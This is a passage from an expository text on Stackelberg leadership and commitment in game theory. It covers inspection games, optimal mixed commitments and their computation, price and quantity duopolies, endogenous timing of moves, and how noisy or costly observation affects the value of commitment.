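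Von Stengel extends the result to any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. Let *s*(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose at most *m* periods out of *n*. If the penalty equals the reward, an inspector with *n* periods and *m* visits left visits with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). This probability is 1/3 for two periods and one visit, and 12/79, or about 15%, in the first month of a year with monthly periods and two visits. If the inspectee in the year-long case intends one violation and the inspector's payoffs are the same as before, commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.91 to 0.70. The gain is smaller because deterrence lasts only as long as the inspector has visits left. An inspectee who sees the second visit in June can violate in July.

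Real inspections also raise false alarms, so an inspector has to decide how much evidence to require before declaring a violation. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the inspectee the procedures in advance. Under what they call reasonable assumptions, the inspectee then complies, and they use this to derive simple criteria for the best procedure. The handbook survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also treats leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

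### How the follower's payoffs set the mix

Maschler's inspector commits to probabilities that also appear in the simultaneous game. In other games, the best commitment is a strategy the leader would never play without commitment. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the following example, in which the leader chooses a row and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
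|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and chooses Left, so each gets 1.

If the leader can commit to Down, the follower chooses Right, and the leader gets 2. Merely promising to play Down would achieve nothing, because the follower knows the leader would gain 1 by switching to Up.

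The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the probability of Down is *d*, the follower expects 1 − *d* from Left and *d* from Right, and so chooses Right once *d* is above 1/2. The leader then gets 3(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 3 − *d*, which falls as *d* rises, so the leader wants to play Down just often enough to keep the follower on Right.

| Probability of Down | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff |
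|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Left | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 2.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |

At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets 2.5. Otherwise the leader can get as close to 2.5 as desired without reaching it.

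Committing to the even mix helps the leader but hurts the follower, who gets only 0.5. The follower gets 1 both in the simultaneous game and when the leader commits to Down.

As with the bridges, the follower must not see the draw before replying. If the leader tosses a coin between Up and Down in public, the follower answers Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader then gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5, which is worse than committing to Down. Conitzer notes that randomising over which action to commit to can never beat committing to the best single action. The extra 0.5 comes from making the follower choose while still uncertain.

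If the follower's payoff for Up and Left rises from 1 to 3, the follower still prefers the same reply in each row, so the leader's best definite action is still Down, worth 2. The follower now expects 3(1 − *d*) from Left and *d* from Right, and switches to Right only when *d* reaches 3/4. The leader does best by playing Down with probability 3/4, which gives an expected payoff of 2.25.

More generally, if the follower's payoff for Up and Left is *c*, the leader has to play Down with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). The leader's payoff falls towards 2, the payoff from Down alone, as *c* grows, and rises towards 3 as *c* shrinks towards 0. These changes in *c* don't affect how the follower ranks the outcomes within each row.

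The ordinal result for pure strategies, which let us transform the follower's payoffs by a different increasing function for each leader action, does not hold for mixed commitments. The follower now weighs a gain in one row against a loss in another, so the relative sizes of those gains and losses matter. We can still add a constant to all the follower's payoffs in one row, since this affects every reply equally, and multiply all the follower's payoffs by the same positive number. Other changes may alter the leader's best mix.

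An error in the leader's estimate of the payoffs can leave the leader much worse off, because the best mix lies at the point where the follower switches. Suppose the leader plays the even mix, believing that *c* is 1, but it is really 1.1. The follower expects 0.55 from Left and 0.5 from Right, so chooses Left. The leader gets 0.5, less than in the simultaneous game. Committing to Down would have given the leader 2 for any positive *c*.

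### How the leader's attitude to risk decides whether to mix

The leader's attitude to risk does not affect the choice of strategy in Conitzer's game. Any leader with the same ranking of outcomes would choose the even mix, because an even chance of the best and second-best outcomes is better than the second-best for certain.

A different ranking gives a different answer. Keep the follower's original payoffs, and change the leader's to those below.

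| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The follower still chooses Left when *d* is below 1/2 and Right when it is above. If the follower chooses Left, the leader gets 2 − *d*, which peaks at 2 when *d* is 0. If the follower chooses Right, the leader gets 3(1 − *d*), which peaks at 1.5 when *d* is 1/2. The leader therefore does best by committing to Up with certainty.

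If the leader's payoff of 3 rises to 10, the leader still ranks the four outcomes in the same order and would still choose Up if limited to definite actions. But the even mix is now worth 5, compared with 2 for Up, so the leader randomises.

In effect, the leader chooses between the second-best outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale from 0 to 1, the second-best outcome has utility 2/3 in the first version and 1/5 in the second. The leader mixes if this utility is below 1/2, which would require raising the payoff of 3 in the first version above 4. Two leaders who face the same follower and rank the outcomes in the same order can therefore make different commitments because one is more cautious.

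The shape of the follower's utility function affects the leader's probabilities when the best commitment is a mix that gives the follower just enough reason to choose the reply the leader wants. It has no effect in the venue game, where the football fan's best commitment is football for certain. The shape of the leader's utility function matters when the leader is choosing between a safe commitment and a risky one.

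### Computing the best commitment

We solved these games by looking for the point where the follower switches actions. With many actions, there are too many such points to search directly. Applying backward induction to a game tree in which the leader first chooses a mix is also impractical, because the leader has infinitely many mixes. Even if we only allow probabilities that are whole percentages, a leader with ten actions has more than four trillion mixes.

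Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to study how hard the problem is for a computer, in 2006. Their method solves it exactly by treating the follower's replies one at a time:

1. Choose one of the follower's actions, *b*\*, and suppose the leader wants the follower to play it.
2. Write down the condition that *b*\* is a best response. If the leader plays each action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the sum of *p*(*a*)*F*(*a*, *b*\*) must be at least as large as the sum of *p*(*a*)*F*(*a*, *b*) for every other reply *b*. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.
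3. Among the mixes that meet these conditions, find the one that gives the leader the most when the follower plays *b*\*, which is the one with the largest sum of *p*(*a*)*L*(*a*, *b*\*).
4. Repeat this for each of the follower's actions, leaving out any that is never a best response.
5. Compare the results and commit to the mix with the highest payoff.

In Conitzer's example, Left is a best response for the follower when *d* is at most 1/2. The leader then gets 1 − *d*, which peaks at 1 when *d* = 0. Right is a best response when *d* is at least 1/2. The leader then gets 3 − *d*, which peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 1/2. Since 2.5 is greater than 1, the leader commits to the even mix.

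Steps 2 and 3 make up a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The method solves one program for each of the follower's actions, so it also takes polynomial time. It relies on the strong Stackelberg assumption that an indifferent follower will choose *b*\*.

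Computing a Nash equilibrium is harder than computing the best commitment. Conitzer notes that no polynomial-time method is known for two-player games in general, and that the problem is PPAD-complete, which most computer scientists take as a sign that no such method exists. In zero-sum games, the best commitment, the Nash strategy and the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff are all the same. Conitzer therefore sees commitment and Nash equilibrium as two ways of extending von Neumann's solution to other games, and the best commitment remains easy to compute.

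The method assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The calculation is much harder if the leader might face any of several kinds of follower. Security agencies have nonetheless used versions of the method to schedule patrols.

### Comparing commitment with simultaneous play

In all these games the leader does at least as well by committing as in the simultaneous game. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that this is true in general, for two kinds of equilibrium in the simultaneous game.

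If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can do at least as well by committing to a strategy as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. The follower's reply is therefore at least as good for the leader as the equilibrium one, and some other commitment may be better still.

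The other kind is correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is an equilibrium if each player does best by obeying when the other obeys. In the venue game, the mediator could toss a coin and send both players to the football or both to the ballet. Each player's expected payoff would be 3.5, compared with 1.43 in the mixed equilibrium.

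A leader can also match their payoff in any correlated equilibrium. When the mediator tells the follower to play *b*, the follower can work out how likely the leader is to play each action. The action *b* must be a best response to this mix, or the follower would disobey. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average over the actions the mediator might recommend to the follower, so at least one recommendation gives the leader that average or more. The leader can commit to the mix that goes with that recommendation, without a mediator. In the venue game, this means committing to football, which gives the leader 5.

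Ties complicate the comparison because the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, so von Stengel and Zamir compare the payoffs as sets. The highest payoff in the leader's range is at least as high as the leader's best equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game, and the lowest is at least as high as the worst.

One example is the game in which the ballet fan gets 0 from football, whether alone or with the football fan. The football fan's payoff from leading can be anywhere from 2 to 5, depending on how often the ballet fan comes to the stadium. In the simultaneous game, the football fan's Nash equilibrium payoffs run from 10/7 to 5. The lowest payoff from leading is therefore higher than the lowest Nash payoff, but well below the highest.

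Leading can help the leader without hurting the follower. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) considers games with a mixed equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Apart from games with special coincidences in the payoffs, the leader can gain by committing to the equilibrium mix, unless that mix also gives the leader the highest guaranteed payoff. The follower then has a reply that raises the leader's payoff and leaves the follower's unchanged. Examples are Maschler's inspector and the football fan who commits to football with probability 5/7, although committing to football for certain is better still for both fans.

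Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem compares leading with playing simultaneously. It doesn't show that leading is better than following, and in some games it isn't. It also depends on having only two players. According to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, most of the conclusions no longer hold with three or more. One difficulty is that several followers still have to play a game among themselves after the leader commits, and they may settle on a different equilibrium from the one the leader intended.

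## Whether it pays to move first or second

A leader who can commit does at least as well as in simultaneous play, but might do even better as the follower. Leading is better in Stackelberg's duopoly, where firms choose quantities and the leader earns 1,800 to the follower's 900. In the mid-1980s, several economists found that the follower often earns more than the leader when firms choose prices instead.

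### A duopoly in prices

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses some but not all of its customers. If one firm charges *p* and the other *q*, the first sells 84 − *p* + *q*/2 units, and production costs nothing. This is a simple case of the model in *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens 2001).

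The first firm's profit, *p*(84 − *p* + *q*/2), is largest at *p* = 42 + *q*/4, so when its rival raises its price, a firm raises its own by a quarter as much. If the firms choose simultaneously, each charges 56. If one firm leads with a price of *p*, the follower charges 42 + *p*/4 and the leader's profit is *p*(105 − 7*p*/8), which is largest at *p* = 60.

| | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
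|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose simultaneously | 56 | 56 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| Firm 1 leads | 60 | 57 | 3,150 | 3,249 |
| Both charge the leader's price | 60 | 60 | 3,240 | 3,240 |

Both firms gain from moving in sequence, but the leader gains 14 and the follower 113. The leader raises its price to draw the follower's price up, and the follower then undercuts the leader and wins some of its customers.

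Van Damme and Hurkens use only the firms' preferences between outcomes to show that this order holds for identical firms, so it doesn't depend on the exact profits. The follower could have matched the leader's price of 60 but preferred 57, so 3,249 is more than 3,240. The leader would have preferred the follower to match, so 3,240 is more than 3,150. The leader could have charged 56 but preferred 60, so 3,150 is more than 3,136.

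As in the quantity duopoly, the leader must be unable to change its choice. Once the follower has set its price at 57, the leader could earn 3,164 by cutting its own price to 56.25.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer named the difference between the two duopolies in their 1985 article *Multimarket Oligopoly*. Two players' choices are strategic substitutes if an increase by one makes an increase by the other less profitable, and strategic complements if it makes an increase by the other more profitable. In the quantity duopoly, a small increase in the first firm's output *x* changes its profit at a rate of 120 − 2*x* − *y* per unit, which falls as the rival's output *y* rises. In the price duopoly, a small increase in its price *p* changes its profit at a rate of 84 − 2*p* + *q*/2, which rises with the rival's price *q*. Reaction curves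 slope down for substitutes and up for complements.

Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, when the two players are identical, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's reaction curve slopes down, and less if it slopes up.

The slope of the reaction curve depends only on how the firm ranks outcomes, because its best replies do. Replacing profit with an increasing function of profit adds a term to the cross effect that is proportional to the firm's marginal gain from raising its own choice. This term is zero on the reaction curve, but away from the curve it can turn a measured complement into a substitute.

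Prices are not always complements, and quantities are not always substitutes. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer found that quantities can be complements if a given percentage change in price always changes demand by the same percentage. In *Demand-Induced Endogenous Price Leadership*, both firms prefer leading or following to moving simultaneously when prices are complements, and both prefer moving simultaneously to following when prices are substitutes.

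The rule can fail when the players differ. Amir and Stepanova (2006), in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, showed that a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better as the leader even in prices. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 110 and firm 2's is still zero. Firm 2 then earns 5,016 by leading and 5,006 by following. Firm 1 sells so little that leading would raise its price only from 114.67 to 115, so firm 2 has little to gain by waiting.

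Private information can reverse the first-mover advantage in quantity competition too. In Gal-Or's *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (1987), the leader knows something about demand that the follower can infer from the leader's output. The leader produces less to make demand look weak, but the follower usually infers the truth anyway. For a wide range of parameters, the follower is better off than the leader.

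### Why following is never a mild disadvantage

Von Stengel (2010) proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play, if the game is symmetric and has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium. The result also requires that a higher choice by one player always helps, or always hurts, an opponent who replies optimally.

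Suppose choices lie on a continuous scale, best replies change smoothly, and a higher choice by the leader helps the follower, as a higher price does.

1. If the leader's best choice is below the simultaneous one, the follower does worse than in simultaneous play.
2. If it is above the simultaneous one, the follower replies with a lower choice than the leader's. The reaction curve crosses the line of equal choices only once, so it stays below that line from there on.
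3. The follower now faces a higher choice than the leader faces, and has replied optimally to it. The leader has not replied optimally to the follower. The follower therefore earns more.

The same argument works with the directions reversed if a higher choice hurts the follower. If the leader's best choice is the same as in the simultaneous game, all three payoffs are equal. Reaction curves may slope up in one place and down in another, and the argument still uses only rankings.

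The venue game breaks one of the theorem's conditions, that a higher choice by one player must either always help or always hurt the other. As one fan becomes more likely to insist on their own favourite venue, the other's payoff from the best reply falls from 5 to 1.43 and then rises to 2. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the fan who follows gets 2, which lies between the 1.43 of the mixed equilibrium and the leader's 5.

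Suppose that two identical firms choose without seeing each other's choices, and one of them can become fast enough to respond to the other, perhaps by installing pricing software or building a more flexible factory. The rival will know if it does. In the price duopoly, the fast firm gains 113, which is more than it could gain by leading, and the rival gains 14. In the quantity duopoly, the fast firm becomes Stackelberg's follower and loses 700.

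The firms' preferences also conflict, because either both want to move second or both want to move first, as von Stengel noted in an earlier version of his paper (2003).

### Choosing to move early or late

Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, asked when two firms would agree on who leads. Each firm wants to lead if reaction curves slope down, but wants the other to lead if they slope up and the firms have similar profit functions. Firms with very different profits may agree. In the example with a unit cost of 110, the high-cost firm earns 35 by following and 22 by leading, so both firms want the low-cost firm to lead.

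In a 1990 model, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky let the players choose the order of moves. In their game with observable delay, each player announces whether it will act early or late and must keep to that announcement. If both pick the same time, they choose their actions simultaneously. Otherwise, the late player sees the early player's choice before making its own.

In the quantity duopoly, moving early is better whatever the rival does. A firm gets 1,600 instead of 900 if the rival is early, and 1,800 instead of 1,600 if the rival is late. Both firms therefore move early, so neither leads. The price duopoly gives the following payoffs, with firm 1's payoff listed first.

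| | Firm 2 moves early | Firm 2 moves late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 moves early** | 3,136, 3,136 | 3,150, 3,249 |
| **Firm 1 moves late** | 3,249, 3,150 | 3,136, 3,136 |

This game has two pure equilibria, each with one firm leading. The payoff rankings are enough to find them, but not to predict which firm will lead. If the firms can't coordinate, a mixed equilibrium is also relevant, and it depends on the exact profits. In it, each firm moves early with probability 14/127, or about 11%, because leading is worth so much less than following. The firms then move in sequence only about 20% of the time, and each expects slightly less profit than it would get by leading.

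Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, gave a counterexample showing that the slopes of the reaction curves alone do not determine the order of moves. Each player's payoff must also move in one direction as the other's choice rises. With this condition, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, derived the order from the signs of the slopes and payoff effects at the simultaneous equilibrium. Suppose a higher choice by either player hurts the other, or that it helps the other in both cases. If both reaction curves slope up at that equilibrium, one player leads, but it could be either. If both slope down, the players move simultaneously. If one slopes up and the other down, the player whose curve slopes down leads.

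In a lobbying contest, one company's reaction curve slopes up and the other's slopes down. Suppose two companies compete for a government contract worth 1,800 to the favourite and 1,200 to the underdog, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If the favourite spent a little more, the underdog would spend less, but if the underdog spent a little more, the favourite would spend more too.

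| | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's expected payoff | Underdog's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 432 | 288 | 648 | 192 |
| Favourite leads | 675 | 225 | 675 | 75 |
| Underdog leads | 400 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

The underdog always does better by moving early, and the favourite then prefers to wait. Both gain, because the underdog's low spending leads the favourite to spend less too. The companies agree on who should lead, so the contest has a unique outcome. The result depends on more than how each company ranks the final outcomes, because each weighs a chance of winning against a cost it is sure to pay.

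People don't always follow these predictions. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) ran the observable-delay game as a laboratory experiment. The theory predicts that both firms produce early, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose to produce late.

### Which firm gives way

In Hamilton and Slutsky's second timing game, with action commitment, a firm can move early only by setting its price, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. If it waits, it sees any price its rival has set. Neither firm can announce in advance when it will move.

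Van Damme and Hurkens found three pure equilibria in the price version. In two of them, one firm leads while the other waits, with a different firm leading in each. In the third, both firms set their simultaneous-move prices early. To choose between the two equilibria with a leader, they used risk dominance, a criterion from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Under this criterion, players start out unsure which equilibrium the other has in mind and reason until their expectations settle on one.

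Van Damme and Hurkens concluded that the firm with the lower costs will lead. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 40 and firm 2 has a unit cost of zero. Firm 1 earns 1,477 by following and 1,400 by leading, a gain of 77 from following. Firm 2 earns 3,844 by following and 3,779 by leading, a gain of 65. The high-cost firm gains more from waiting, so it wants to wait whenever the low-cost firm does. The low-cost firm is therefore the first to stop waiting and lead.

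Both firms rank the payoffs in the same order, so the ranking can't determine which one leads. That depends on how much each firm would gain or lose, and on what the firms may do while they are uncertain. Van Damme and Hurkens found that a simplified version, in which each firm can only wait or set its leader price, selects the wrong equilibrium. In an earlier paper, they had found that the low-cost firm also leads when firms choose quantities, where leading is the more attractive role.

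Two firms that both want to follow may each wait for the other to move. According to *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), Steg showed in 2015 that a second-mover advantage may lead to a war of attrition, in which each player gives up at a random time. Pasche (2026), in *Strategically delayed price adjustment in oligopoly and aggregated price dynamics*, uses a similar contest to explain why prices respond slowly to changes in cost.

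In Pasche's model, each firm signals how long it is prepared to keep its old price after costs change. The firm with the shorter limit adjusts at once. It charges its best reply to the rival's old price, then switches to the leader's price when the rival moves. The rival loses profit while it waits, so its limit is the delay at which this loss equals the later gain from following. The limit depends on the size of the profits and how heavily the firm discounts the future. If the firms' costs end up far apart, they may no longer compete to follow, and then they have no reason to delay.

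*To commit or not to commit* tested the action-commitment game in an experiment where firms choose quantities. Hamilton and Slutsky had predicted that one firm would emerge as leader, but this was extremely rare. The Cournot outcome was common, and the subjects sometimes colluded. The Cournot outcome is also an equilibrium of this game, since committing early to 40 units is a best response to a rival who does the same. However, waiting is never worse than committing to 40, and is better if the rival commits to any other quantity.

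### When players can add to an earlier choice

The timing games assume that each player acts once. A firm that has produced 40 units can often produce more, but it can't unmake those 40. In *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, Romano and Yildirim (2005) studied two-round games in which players see each other's first choices and can then add to their own.

A player can lead in these games only if it wants to do more than it would in simultaneous play. A leader who wants to do less can't commit to it, because everyone knows it will add more later. In the lobbying contest, the underdog would lead by spending 200, and the favourite would answer with 400. The underdog's best reply to 400 is about 293, so it would then spend more. Romano and Yildirim found that the underdog can't lead in this version. The possible outcomes range from simultaneous play to the one in which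 the favourite leads. Both companies miss out on the payoffs they would have had if the underdog could have promised to spend only once, which were 800 for the favourite and 200 for the underdog.

Romano and Yildirim determine whether a leader wants to do more or less by multiplying the effect of the follower's choice on the leader's payoff by the slope of the follower's reaction curve. The leader wants to do more if the product is positive and less if it is negative.

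| Game | Effect of a higher choice on the other player | Reaction curves | Leader's choice compared with simultaneous play | Can a player lead if both can add later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities of similar goods | Hurts | Slope down | Higher | Yes |
| Contributions to a public good | Helps | Slope down | Lower | No |
| Arms spending by rivals | Hurts | Slope up | Lower | No |
| Prices of similar goods | Helps | Slope up | Higher | Yes |

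The leader in the price duopoly wants to charge 60. If firms can lower an announced price but not raise it, perhaps because a rise would anger customers, the leader cannot commit to 60 because it can still cut its price later, so both firms charge 56.

In the quantity duopoly, the rule allows a range of outcomes between Cournot's and Stackelberg's, a case that Garth Saloner solved in 1987. For example, one firm might produce 50 units and the other 35, for profits of 1,750 and 1,225. The second firm limits its disadvantage by producing its 35 units in the first round. The first firm then does best by producing exactly 50, because if it made fewer, the second would add to its output, and if it made more, the price would fall without the second firm cutting back.

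The set of possible outcomes depends only on the reaction curves and each player's ranking of outcomes. But if acting early costs even slightly more than acting late, the intermediate outcomes disappear. A follower who gains nothing by acting early will wait, and the leader then has no reason to stop at 50. Either one firm leads and the other acts only in the second round, or both wait and choose simultaneously. Which happens can depend on the exact payoffs, because the leader weighs the extra cost of acting early against the gain from leading.

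## Whether the follower can see the commitment

A player who waits becomes a follower only if they learn what the leader has done. In the timing games, the firm that waits sees its rival's price or output exactly. A real firm may have to rely on trade gossip or sales estimates, and someone planning an attack may see only a few of a guard's patrols. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight chance of error in the follower's information eliminates the leader's advantage.

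### Bagwell's game

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. The example works like a small duopoly game in which the leader chooses a large or medium output and the follower chooses a small or medium one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower chooses Small | Follower chooses Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses Large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
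| **Leader chooses Medium** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader does better with Medium whatever the follower does, so the follower also chooses Medium and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice, it responds to Large with Small and to Medium with Medium. The leader therefore chooses Large and gets 5, while the follower gets 2.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell showed that only one equilibrium in pure strategies remains, and that it is the one from simultaneous play:

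1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader chooses Large. The follower's strategy is a best response to the leader's, so the follower acts as if certain that the leader chose Large.
2. A "Medium" report doesn't shake this certainty. The follower knows that reports are sometimes wrong, and puts this one down to error.
3. The follower therefore chooses Small whatever the report.
4. A leader who expects Small regardless gets 6 from Medium and 5 from Large, so it switches to Medium. Large was not an equilibrium choice after all.
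5. If the follower expects Medium, it ignores the report in the same way and always chooses Medium. The leader then gets 4 from Medium and 3 from Large, and has no reason to switch.

The second step fails if reports are perfect, because a "Medium" report could then never follow a choice of Large, and the follower would have to accept that the leader had chosen Medium. If errors are possible, however rare, the follower can always attribute a "Medium" report to an error.

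The argument requires that every report be possible after every choice, and that the follower have a single best reply to each choice. It uses only the ranking of the payoffs, so the result is the same for any payoffs with that ranking.

### The mixed equilibrium near Stackelberg's

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that, under certain regularity conditions, such a game also has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as observation errors become rarer.

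In Bagwell's game, the leader chooses Large 99% of the time when reports are wrong 1% of the time. The follower gains 1 by choosing Small rather than Medium if the leader chose Large, and loses 1 if the leader chose Medium, so it chooses Small whenever Large is more likely. After a "Large" report, Large is almost certain. After a "Medium" report, Large and Medium are equally likely, because the probability that the leader chose Large and the report was wrong (0.99 × 0.01) equals the probability that the leader chose Medium and the report was right (0.01 × 0.99). The follower is then indifferent and can randomise.

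The leader must also be indifferent between Small and Medium. Choosing Medium adds 1 to its payoff for any given reply, but a reply of Medium instead of Small lowers its payoff by 2. The leader is therefore indifferent if choosing Medium raises the probability of a Medium reply by 0.5. If the follower answers a "Medium" report with Medium with probability *s*, the increase is 0.99*s* − 0.01*s*, so *s* is 0.5/0.98, or about 51%.

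| Chance of a wrong report | Leader chooses Large | Follower answers a "Medium" report with Medium | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 51% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 62.5% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 4.67 |

The leader must sometimes choose Medium, or the follower would have no reason to pay attention to the reports. Turocy found that this equilibrium exists as long as the reports are correct at least 75% of the time.

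These probabilities depend on the exact payoffs. If the follower's worst payoff, from choosing Medium against Large, falls from 1 to −8, the follower still ranks the four outcomes in the same order but needs much stronger evidence before it will choose Medium. If 1% of reports are wrong, the leader then has to choose Medium about 9% of the time instead of 1%. The leader's payoffs determine how often the follower must react. If the leader's best payoff rises from 6 to 8, the leader gains more from cheating, so the follower has to answer a "Medium" report with Medium 76% of the time. The equilibrium then exists only if reports are right at least five times in six. For any payoffs with this ranking, though, the equilibrium approaches Large and Small as errors become rarer.

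Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Besides Bagwell's pure equilibrium and the one near Stackelberg's outcome, the game has a third, in which the leader chooses Large only 1% of the time and gets 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection favors the one near Stackelberg's outcome. But according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014), Oechssler and Schlag found in 2000 that nearly all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined led to the outcome of simultaneous play.

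In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that in games with several leaders and followers, small errors in observing commitments preserve at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the error-free game, provided the payoffs contain no exact coincidences. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* shows that this result can fail in markets where the reward for a commitment depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

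### How certain a follower can be

In Bagwell's model, the follower disregards a report of the leader's move because it is already certain what the leader did. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer find such certainty implausible, since people are rarely sure of another person's preferences, beliefs or good sense.

A small doubt about whether the leader did what it intended is enough to change the result. Suppose the leader slips 5% of the time, doing the opposite of what it intended, while reports are still wrong 1% of the time. If the follower expects Medium and gets a "Large" report, a slip (0.05 × 0.99) is about five times as likely as a wrong report (0.95 × 0.01). The follower therefore believes the report and chooses Small. Knowing this, the leader does better by intending Large, and the only pure equilibrium is now close to Stackelberg's outcome. In this game, the result changes in this way whenever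 slips are more common than wrong reports.

Missing reports are also less damaging than wrong ones. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice exactly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which has happened. An uninformed follower that expects Large chooses Small. The leader gets 5 from Large. It gets 4 from Medium if the follower sees the choice and 6 if not. Large is therefore an equilibrium choice, even in pure strategies, if *p* is at least 1/2.

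Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example ranks the outcomes exactly as Bagwell's does, but its payoffs are spaced differently:

| | Follower chooses Small | Follower chooses Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses Large** | 7, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Leader chooses Medium** | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

Here the leader gains more by choosing Medium unseen, and Large is an equilibrium choice only if *p* is at least 3/4. If *p* were 0.6, the leader would choose Large in Bagwell's game and Medium in this one.

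### When the follower has to pay to look

Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that a similar problem arises when the follower must pay a fee to learn the leader's exact choice. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it never pays, however small the fee. The leader then has no reason to play differently than in the simultaneous game.

As with noisy reports, a mixed equilibrium can restore the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game can pay 0.1 to see the leader's choice, and the leader chooses Large 90% of the time. Without looking, the follower's best choice is Small, which gives it 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 on average. If it looks, it gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 on average before the fee, or 2.1 after it. The follower is therefore indifferent and can look half the time. Medium then gives the leader 6 or 4 with equal probability, averaging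 5, the same as Large. The leader therefore earns its full Stackelberg payoff. This equilibrium requires a fee below 0.5.

The rescue fails in some games where players choose from a continuous range. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, proved that in a large class of contests, any fee for observing the leader's move, however small, eliminates the value of leading. The class includes the lobbying contest, in which both companies did best when the underdog led.

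Suppose the favourite must pay 1 to see what the underdog has spent. Whether or not it looks, the favourite has a single best amount to spend, given what it knows or believes. The underdog's payoff, averaged over the chance that the favourite looks, also peaks at a single amount. The underdog therefore never randomises, so the favourite can work out the underdog's spending without paying to see it. The favourite doesn't look, and both companies spend what they would in the simultaneous contest. Although the favourite never pays the fee, the fee lowers its expected payoff from 800 to 648 and the underdog's from 200 to 192.

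The favourite can't solve this by promising to look. If the underdog believed the promise and spent 200, the favourite could save the fee by spending 400 without looking, and the underdog would then want to spend more than 200.

Morgan and Várdy found that commitment survives small fees in what they call tournaments, where the follower pays to see the result of the leader's effort rather than the effort itself. A long jumper can work out how hard a rival will try, but not how far the rival will jump, because luck also affects the distance, so measuring the jump is worth a small fee. In lobbying, by contrast, it may be easy to find out what a rival has paid a lobbying firm, but the effect of the money stays hidden until officials decide.

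Their later article, *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), extends the negative result to the standard duopolies, in which firms choose quantities or prices. It also finds that leading regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example in quantal-response equilibrium, where they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

### Testing noisy observation in the laboratory

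Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, had the same ranking as Bagwell's.

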